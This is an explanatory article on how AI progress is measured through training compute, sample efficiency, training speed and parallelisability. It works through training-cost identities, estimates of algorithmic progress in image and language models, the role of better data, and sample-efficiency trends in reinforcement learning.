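# Sample efficiency, training speed and parallelisability as measures of AI progress

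## The resources that training uses and how they are counted

Sample efficiency, training speed and parallelisability measure what it takes to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a given level of performance. Sample efficiency concerns the number of examples, training speed the elapsed time, and parallelisability how much extra chips shorten that time. Researchers more often report a fourth measure, compute efficiency, which concerns the number of arithmetic operations. All four track progress by how much less it takes to match a score that some system has already reached, whereas the more familiar approach is to track rising scores on standard tests.

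A method can do better on one measure and worse on another. It may learn from fewer examples but need more arithmetic for each one. A training run may finish sooner only because it used more examples and more chips.

### What happens in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training searches for parameter values that make these predictions good, and it proceeds in optimiser steps. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a manual on training with many chips, divides a step into three operations. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the network to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they work backwards from the errors to compute the gradient, which gives, for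 each parameter, the direction and rate at which the error would change if that parameter moved slightly. The optimiser, the rule for updating the parameters, then shifts them all a little in the direction that lowers the error.

Each training step starts from the parameter values that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run one after another. Within a step, different chips can compute the gradients for different pieces of text at the same time, because these gradients don't depend on each other.

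A sample is one unit of training experience. For an image classifier it is an image, for a language model a token, and for a system that learns by trial and error one interaction with its environment, such as a move in a game. The batch size is the number of samples processed before each optimiser step. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. Many runs last for several epochs, so samples can be counted in two ways. The number of unique samples counts each distinct sample once, while the number of samples processed includes every repeat. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models give the example of an unnamed model trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, which makes 61 billion unique samples and about 10 trillion samples processed. A claim about the model's sample efficiency means little unless the reader knows which count it uses.

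A language model's performance is usually measured by its validation loss, the average prediction error on text kept out of training. The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reserved 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for this measurement, which they call test loss.

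Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, but *How to Scale Your Model*, JAX's online guide to large-scale training, warns that many sources write "FLOPs" for this rate. Older papers also measure compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

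### Fixing the performance or fixing the resource

An old training method and a new one can be compared by plotting loss against training compute for each. A vertical line through the plot shows the difference in loss when both methods use the same compute. A horizontal line shows how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss, which gives a ratio. For example, the new method might need a third as much compute as the old one. The same comparisons can be made with samples or hours instead of compute.

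Most published results are of the vertical kind. They report a higher score than before, often without trying to hold the resource fixed. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) explains why such results are hard to add up. Tasks are scored in different units (accuracy, game ratings, translation scores), and even within one unit, gains of the same size can differ in how impressive they are. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points, because the first divides the number of errors by about 500 and the second does not quite halve it.

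A ratio of resources has no such units. "Half the compute for the same result" means the same in translation as in image recognition, and the ratio can be expressed as a doubling time and compared with other technologies. OpenAI's 2020 post *AI and Efficiency*, which accompanied Hernandez and Brown's paper, makes that comparison with DNA sequencing (efficiency doubling every 10 months), transistor density (every 2 years) and solar energy (every 6 years). As of 2026, *AI software progress*, a running collection of data from the research institute Epoch AI, still describes algorithmic progress as reaching the same capabilities with less computation.

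Comparing compute at equal loss also reveals gains that look trivial in a comparison of loss at equal compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss was proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.050, provided that each model had the best size for its compute budget. On that curve, cutting the loss by 5% takes about 2.8 times the compute. A new method that cut the loss by 5% at equal compute would therefore reduce the compute needed to reach the old loss by a factor of about 2.8. The exponent comes from one type of model and one collection of web text, so the conversion would differ for other models and data.

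Measuring the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance has two limitations. The measurement can't be made until some system has reached that level, and it leaves out the resources used to get there the first time. It can also count against a method that was an advance in another respect. Hernandez and Brown retrained VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014, and compared it with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. VGG-11 ended up more accurate, but it took about 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's level. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI: the Neglected Dimensions* lists ten kinds of resource, including data, computation, calendar time, energy and human labour. It proposes counting something as an advance if it extends the Pareto surface, the set of systems that no rival can beat on one dimension without losing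 on another. This is a sensible test of whether anything has improved, but it gives no rate of improvement. Measuring a rate still requires fixing one quantity and counting another.

### How the counts are linked

A few identities connect the resources. The simplest is

samples processed = optimiser steps × batch size.

Llama 1, an early model from Meta, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a later model from the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14 trillion. Hugging Face gives their batch sizes as about 4 million and about 60 million tokens. If the batch size stayed constant through each run, Llama 1 took 350,000 steps and the DeepSeek model took about 233,000, so the later run processed ten times as many tokens in a third fewer steps.

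Arithmetic enters through

training compute = samples processed × FLOP per sample.

For image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown multiply the operations per image by the images per epoch and the number of epochs. For language models there is a rule of thumb, that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives it from the matrix multiplications that make up nearly all the work. In the forward pass each parameter multiplies one incoming value and the chip adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size. One finds how the loss depends on the parameters themselves, the other how it depends on the values that came in from the layer below, so that the calculation can continue downwards. That adds 4 FLOP, hence

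training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed.

Farhadi and Pratt (2026) still taught this formula in a University of Washington lecture in March 2026. It holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its component networks, the parameter count should include only the parameters that the token activates. The formula also omits the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. This computation grows with the length of the text and exceeds the rest of the model's computation at roughly 64,000 tokens in a model whose internal vectors have 8,000 entries. Researchers also count parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens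 into vectors, while DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 included them.

Time comes in as

elapsed time = optimiser steps × seconds per step.

The seconds per step depend on the FLOP in a step and on how fast the chips get through them. That speed is the number of chips, times the peak rate of each, times utilisation, the share of the peak that the run achieves in practice. (Some software discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later. Hugging Face recommends leaving these repeated operations out of utilisation, since they bring the end of training no closer.) Putting the pieces together gives the formula that EleutherAI, an open research group, uses to plan its runs: elapsed time is training compute divided by the combined speed of the chips. Cost follows as

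cost = chips × elapsed time × price per chip-hour.

Lecture slides from Linköping University (2025) estimate that training Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP (the rule of thumb gives 7.2 × 10²³). At 40% utilisation, training would take about 71,600 days on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or 150 days on the 480 chips of the Berzelius supercomputer.

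The time formula can also be rearranged to calculate training compute from chips, hours and utilisation. The European Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the estimate is within 30%. A reported figure for training compute is therefore approximate, and it covers only part of the compute used to develop a model. The Commission lets providers leave out evaluation, exploratory research and failed experiments in making synthetic data, and Hernandez and Brown likewise count only the final run of a finished design. The compute a laboratory used to find the design is a separate quantity, and it may matter more for the speed of research.

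### A small model in round numbers

For example, a language model with 1 billion parameters that reaches a target loss after 20 billion tokens, in batches of 1 million tokens, needs 20,000 steps and 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Eight chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, close to the figure that the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, deliver a total of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 50% utilisation. Each step then takes 1.5 seconds, and the run takes 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours and 20 minutes. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the run costs $200.

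The table compares this run with two variations that reach the same loss. Their token counts are invented, but they differ from this run's in realistic directions. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer samples, and that above the critical batch size, larger batches save few steps and use many more samples.

| | Baseline | Twice the parameters | Twice the batch size and chips |
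|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Tokens processed | 20 billion | 14 billion | 24 billion |
| Batch size (tokens) | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Optimiser steps | 20,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.68 × 10²⁰ | 1.44 × 10²⁰ |
| Chips | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Elapsed time | 8 h 20 min | 11 h 40 min | 5 h |
| Cost | $200 | $280 | $240 |

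The larger model uses 30% fewer tokens but 40% more compute, time and money. The larger batch on more chips cuts the time by 40% but uses a fifth more of everything else except steps. Whether either change is an improvement depends on which resources the person training the model is short of. If the baseline's 20 billion tokens were 5 billion unique tokens seen four times each, every figure in its column would be the same, because the identities have no term for repetition. Only an experiment can show whether the model would still reach the same loss.

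### OpenAI's list of measures

OpenAI's post is mainly about training compute, though it names some other measures. It reports a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown say they chose compute because arithmetic, rather than memory or communication between chips, was usually the limit in their own research. A group with idle chips and little data would have had reason to choose a different resource.

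One measure is the cost of training in dollars. According to the post, this is less informative about algorithms because it also reflects better hardware, higher utilisation and cheaper cloud services. Cost can fall much more than compute. Entrants to DAWNBench, a public contest in fast and cheap training, cut the cost of training a model to a standard level of image recognition from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, whereas Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold fall in training compute for the same level between 2015 and 2019. The post also mentions the cost of running a finished model, but describes it as important mainly for its economic consequences and likely to have less effect on future research.

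The post covers the remaining measures briefly. It describes sample efficiency as key when data are scarce, as they are for many tasks of interest. Faster training speeds up research, and it can also be taken as a measure of how parallelisable the learning of a capability is.

These claims need testing, and the identities already give some reason for caution. When data are scarce, a method can use fewer unique samples by processing the same ones many times, but then compute becomes the scarce resource. Elapsed time is an unreliable sign of parallelisability because it also falls when each chip gets faster or utilisation improves, even if no more work is done in parallel. Hernandez and Brown themselves separate the number of chips a researcher can get, which is mostly a question of money, from the number that can usefully work on the problem, which they call a scientific question. A shorter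 run speeds up research to the extent that people were waiting for it. If a group spends most of its week deciding what to try next, or waiting for chips that other experiments are using, halving its training time would make its research much less than twice as fast.

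## Training compute needed to reach a fixed result

Compute efficiency is the most useful measure when chips are scarce and training examples are plentiful. Most published rates of "algorithmic progress" are based on it, so it is a convenient reference for the other measures.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained later networks on the same 1.28 million images, mostly with public code and the settings that came with it, and recorded how many epochs each took to reach that accuracy. EfficientNet's designers supplied the figure for their network, which was the most efficient. AlexNet took 90 epochs and EfficientNet-b0 took 4. The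 compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months, compared with the 11-fold improvement in hardware that the original Moore's law implies for the same period.

For each network that held the efficiency record, the table splits the gain over AlexNet into two factors, the reduction in epochs and the reduction in FLOP per epoch. A factor below 1 means the network needed more epochs, or more FLOP per epoch, than AlexNet.

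| Network | Epochs to reach AlexNet's level | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOP per epoch | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed an eleventh as many epochs as AlexNet, but each epoch took 2.6 times as much arithmetic. ShuffleNet v2 needed 20 epochs, against GoogLeNet's 8, but each took 5.5 times less arithmetic than AlexNet's. From GoogLeNet to ShuffleNet v2, compute efficiency therefore rose almost sixfold, even though 2.5 times as many images had to be processed. Counting epochs alone would have shown a decline. Among the networks that never held the record, Wide ResNet-50 has the largest gap between the two measures. It matched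 AlexNet in 7 epochs but needed about 15 times as much arithmetic per image, so it used 16% more compute overall.

These epochs measure the total number of images processed, including repeats. Every network trained on the same number of unique images, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether any of them could have reached the same result with fewer.

The 44-fold figure is also sensitive to when AlexNet's designers stopped training. AlexNet had reached 78.8% by epoch 62, and the remaining 0.3 percentage points took 28 more epochs, nearly a third of its training compute. If training had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain, or a doubling time of about 18 months.

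The learning rate, which sets how far each optimiser step moves the parameters, had a larger effect. The usual schedule cut it tenfold after 30 epochs, and many of the later networks passed AlexNet's level at epoch 31, right after the cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four but did not meaningfully change the networks' final accuracy. Designers normally tune a network for its final accuracy, and how early it passes an old record depends partly on the learning-rate schedule. Hernandez and Brown did little other tuning for early learning, and they suspect that more would have increased the gains further.

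The rate varies by task. In English-to-French translation, the transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models build, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every 6 months. Estimates also differ within image recognition. A doubling every 16 months is 1.7-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold, with an 80% interval from 1.8-fold to 6-fold.

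### Yearly estimates for language models

Researchers can't easily repeat this exercise with large language models. Retraining them costs too much, developers often keep their training compute secret, and tests are useful for only a year or two until the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Most estimates therefore come from records of existing models.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted an equation to 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, number of training tokens and date. They found that the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year, or some 22,000-fold over the period. These figures cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text, but not post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions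 or to reason at length.

The equation assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's first author, calls this clearly false in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, giving his own views, not the institute's. Large budgets and good methods also tend to occur together, so one can't tell from the records how much each contributed to an improvement. Parker Whitfill has argued that, for such reasons, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Ho calls this argument potentially devastating.

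A later study tried to get around the shortage of long-lived tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one numerical scale. Their equation predicts a model's score on a test from the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. If the two are equal the score is 50%, and as capability rises the score climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve. Old and new models can then share a scale even if they never took the same test. The second step relates capability to compute:

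capability = k × log(training compute) + b.

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the software, meaning everything except the amount of compute. Models in a family that shares algorithms and data have the same b, so comparing them gives an estimate of k. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four members each, gave an average k of 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. This is equivalent to multiplying training compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, every year.

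The estimate's main weakness is its sensitivity to k. Because k is an exponent, a small change in it makes a large difference to the result. If extra compute does little for capability, better software must account for more of the rise. Taken alone, the first two Llama generations imply gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. The study found no reason for the discrepancy and kept all three.

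Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a more direct method in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on a composite index of ten tests, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the score with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold on an average weighted by his own judgement of each line's reliability. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, since some rested on very few models. A line can also start too high. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same mark with much less compute, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress.

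Scher measured catch-up, the fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that somebody has already reached. Later developers know that the goal is attainable and can train on text generated by earlier models, so the compute needed to reach a new capability may fall more slowly. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, objected that the result was due to two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16-fold while the average fell to 44-fold. Shah withdrew that objection but still argued that newer models have had more chance to fit the tests, and that many of them reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. He agreed, however, that threefold a year is too low for catch-up. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed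 to match a particular DeepSeek model, and Shah predicted about 13-fold.

In his essay, Ho surveys these estimates and settles on about 10-fold a year, but warns that his answer might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, with later data) |
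| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | The most capable models, known distilled models excluded | 6-fold | 1 to 50, across Llama families |
| Scher, overall view | Catch-up, post-training included | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | All training, post-training included | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

(A distilled model learned from the outputs of a larger model.) The ranges overlap, but the rows differ in what they cover, so averaging them would make little sense. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, takes three well-known figures with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and argues that the match is a coincidence. Two of them concern training, and he thinks each is misleading for a different reason. The third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

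### Gains that grow with scale

Each of these rates expresses the gain as a single multiplier, as if a method that saves 90% of the compute in a small run would also save 90% in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the savings from the most important advances vary with scale.

They first tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain piece by piece. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions, such as earlier ways of normalising values and encoding word order. Most of the newer components reduced training compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from earlier networks to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.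 Adding published estimates for innovations they didn't test still left the total below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared how transformers and LSTMs improve with compute. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an earlier kind of network that reads text one token after another. For both, loss followed a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × (training compute)^(−a),

where 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, since text is never fully predictable. The exponent a was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's loss therefore falls faster as compute grows, and the gap between the two widens. To match a transformer that used compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. Dividing by C gives a gain proportional to C^0.39, which grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If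 the exponents were equal, C would cancel and the gain would be the same at every scale. That is nearly the case between a modern transformer and one with its newer components removed, whose exponents were 0.093 and 0.089.

The gap between the LSTM and the transformer widened as the target loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. At the compute budgets of 2017, the ratio is about 77. The 2024 study had put the transformer's contribution at only about sevenfold, a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues quote 60-fold from the same work.

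Developers also saved compute by changing how they divided it between model size and training text, and this saving grows with scale. The 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues implied that developers should use most of any extra compute for a larger model and relatively little for more text. The Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules lead to similar results at modest compute budgets, but the older one wastes more compute as budgets grow.

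For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounts for 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. The total gain averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes might give a gain of only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over a decade. A small laboratory and a large one that adopted the same inventions would have seen very different rates of progress.

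The rate also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and only train larger mixture-of-experts transformers each year. Compute efficiency measured against LSTMs would still improve by about 63% a year, because the transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. Against ordinary dense transformers, the advantage would stay at about twofold, so the growth rate would be zero. A yearly rate for compute efficiency therefore means little without a stated baseline and amount of compute.

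The size of the effect at the frontier remains uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. Ho points out that the conclusions about large models require extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers well and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the general finding has some independent support. A University of Chicago group reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, based on a literature review and its own small tests, that the largest past advances needed a lot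 of compute to develop and validate.

### Better data that looks like better algorithms

Estimates from historical records also count cleaner or better-chosen training text as algorithmic progress, because they attribute to algorithms any improvement that the growth in compute doesn't explain. Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem because their networks were all trained on the same images. A comparison between a model from 2019 and a model from 2025 lacks that control when each was trained on text its developer chose.

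*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the measured gain credited to algorithms comes from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it now synthetic (written by other models) and aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well. Ho finds this plausible, partly because the algorithms have changed too little to explain the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so a 10-fold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 nearly a million times more efficient, yet the two are still recognisably the same kind of network.

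Synthetic data can also make training appear to need less compute than it did. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT learned from. Distillation therefore saves compute only for a company that already has the large model. Studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress, so distillation can't explain all of it.

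Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the two influences by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text, and they trained small models on the combinations with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss is no use for comparing models that learned from different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave 3.7-fold. Making both changes gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold that comes from multiplying the two. (The yearly figure is close to the 1.6-fold in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in training a small language model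 quickly.)

This is good evidence that data mattered more at that scale and on those tests, but the result may not hold for others. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages. The tests consist of everyday English prose, and Patel and Han suspect that they barely measured what models learned from the Pile's other material. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality and may gain more from a larger quantity of it. Much of the research on model design has також aimed to keep very large training runs from breaking down. Those methods made more compute usable by making larger runs possible, but that benefit doesn't appear as a saving in FLOP at 10¹⁹.

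A larger role for data is compatible with gains that depend on scale, because better data may itself change how steeply performance rises with compute. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test this because they trained all their models on one collection of web text. Ho thinks both explanations are partly right, but he notes that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. That is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need ever larger training runs.

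Millidge allows that algorithms may now be contributing more than they did between 2022 and 2024. He mentions new attention designs, the Muon optimiser, and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning also depends partly on data, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. It became practical for language models once pre-training had made them good enough to succeed some of the time.

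## Sample efficiency, or how many examples a learner needs

When examples are scarcer than chips, the more useful measure is sample efficiency. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines it for a given task, score and algorithm as

sample efficiency = 1 / S,

where S is the number of samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task.

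The ranking of two learners can depend on the target score. Suppose learner A scores 60n / (n + 10) after n thousand samples, and learner B scores 100n / (n + 50). A improves quickly at first but stays below 60, while B starts slowly and keeps climbing towards 100. Their learning curves cross at 50,000 samples, where both score 50.

| Target score | Samples A needs | Samples B needs |
|---|---|---|
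| 30 | 10,000 | 21,400 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 55 | 110,000 | 61,100 |
| 70 | never reaches it | 116,700 |

A is about twice as sample-efficient as B at a target of 30, but B is 1.8 times as efficient as A at a target of 55. Dorner found a real case in LASER, a 2019 system that plays Atari games. LASER scored well after 200 million frames of play, but its score had risen in an unusually straight line, so it was not more sample-efficient at the lower scores Dorner used as targets.

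### Which samples to count

The formula does not specify which samples to count in S. Besides unique samples or all samples processed, S could include only samples from the new task, excluding any earlier training data. The choice matters far more for a pretrained model than for a network that starts from random parameter values, where every sample comes from the task and the only question is whether to count repeats.

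Suppose an insurer wants a language model to sort its letters by subject. It takes a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and trains it further on ten labelled letters of 300 tokens each, for five epochs. The letters contain 3,000 unique tokens, and the model processes 15,000 tokens in this further training. If pretraining went through its text only once, including it brings both counts to about 15 trillion, five billion times the 3,000 tokens in the letters. The insurer might also put the ten letters in the prompt without training the model further.

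One argument for counting only the ten letters is that the insurer has to pay someone to label each one, whereas it can't change the 15 trillion tokens used in pretraining. Many other users also share the pretraining. If learning each task from scratch took 100 million tokens, pretraining would use fewer tokens overall once about 150,000 tasks had drawn on it. We also count this way for people, since we don't add a new clerk's years of reading to the number of letters it took to train her.

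On the other hand, the ten letters may not have taught the model much. If its pretraining text included thousands of sorted letters, the ten examples only indicated which existing skills to use. A developer could then raise the model's apparent sample efficiency by adding similar letters to the pretraining text, without improving how the model learns.

There is some evidence for this concern. The ARC Prize Foundation's tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the foundation's third test, describes how a developer can defeat the purpose of such tests by having a model generate puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that a program confirms as correct. Over millions of puzzles, this covers the range of possible puzzles so densely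 that the model has little left to learn from the test's examples. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, but the model's reasoning named the colours that those numbers represent in the puzzles.

The foundation also argues that current models reason well only in fields that their pretraining covered. If so, ten examples might be enough to teach a model to sort letters but far too few for a task that people rarely write about.

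But adding everything together treats a token of web text and a token of a labelled letter as equal, although web text costs almost nothing and labelling a letter takes somebody's time. The number of new examples is the useful figure for planning a project, provided that the pretraining is stated beside it. Showing that learning methods have improved requires comparing methods with the same pretraining, or learners that start with none.

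### Trends in games and simulated robots

Dorner's study measured progress in reinforcement learning from scratch, which avoids the problem of pretraining. In each interaction, an agent (the system being trained) takes an action, and its environment returns a new state and a reward.

Dorner searched systematically for papers on popular benchmarks and used their training curves to find how many samples each system took to reach a fixed score. He did not retrain the systems, because results in this field are notoriously hard to reproduce. He then fitted an exponential curve to the lowest sample count known at each publication date. The Atari results use the median score across 57 games, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human reference gets 1. The other results concern continuous control, in which an agent moves the joints of a simulated body. The agent receives either the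 simulator's description of the body's state or only images of it.

| Benchmark | Performance held fixed | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | level of DQN (2015) | 11 months |
| Atari, 57 games | level of Double DQN | 10 months |
| Atari, 57 games | level of Dueling DQN | 15 months |
| Atari, 57 games | level of C51 (2017) | 18 months |
| HalfCheetah, from simulator state | 2,000 points | 9 months |
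| Walker Walk, from images | 400 points | 5 months |

DQN was DeepMind's first system to learn most of these games, and the other three Atari systems are its descendants. Across all the continuous control tasks and scores that Dorner examined, doubling times for sample efficiency averaged 11 months (range 5 to 24) when systems learned from simulator state and 5 months (range 4 to 9) when they learned from images.

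The fastest of these trends can't last. If the Walker Walk trend continued, an agent would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. The image-based benchmark had also existed only since 2018. The record for C51's level changed just once in three years, so the doubling time for that level may rest on one noisy result. Dorner found no improvement in 2020 on the full set of Atari games. His figures describe a few years of unusually rapid progress and shouldn't be read as a current rate.

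While sample efficiency was rising, the most ambitious projects were using far more samples. Between 2015 and 2020, the largest number of frames used per game grew 450-fold, from 200 million to 90 billion. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is a rise from 39 days of play to nearly 48 years. (Dorner gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, but must mean days.) The best median score doubled about every 12 months with unlimited frames, and about every 23 months with a limit of 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half the progress came from using more samples and the rest from better algorithms and more compute.

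Part of the gain in sample efficiency also came from researchers starting to care about it. Rainbow, a 2017 system that combined several improvements to DQN, became more than ten times as sample-efficient on about half of the games when researchers later retuned it, mainly by updating the network more often for each new interaction.

### How an agent gets more from each interaction

That retuning works because DQN and its successors store what happens to them. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. After each interaction the program stores the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s′. To update the network, it draws a random batch from this store and moves each estimate towards

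r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′ and γ is a number slightly below 1. Using an old interaction again isn't redundant, because the estimate for s′ may have changed since the last time. If a reward arrives only at the end of a long sequence of moves, repeated updates pass the information back towards the earlier moves.

The replay ratio is the number of updates per interaction. DQN's was 0.25, whereas BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), a system from 2023, works best at 8. Over 100,000 interactions, BBF makes 800,000 updates where DQN would have made 25,000, so it needs 32 times as much computation for a network of the same size. With 32 stored interactions in each batch, each interaction passes through the network about 256 times, compared with 8 for DQN. A network trained this many times on the same data tends to overfit, meaning that it fits chance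 features of its early experience. BBF counters this by periodically resetting some of its parameters and continuing to train on the stored data.

Another approach is to learn a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next. The agent can then practise on predicted experience, as DreamerV3 does, or search through possible futures before it moves, as EfficientZero V2 does. Predicted steps don't count as samples because they don't happen in the environment. But they take computation and memory, and errors in the model limit what the agent can learn from them, as Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) point out in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*.

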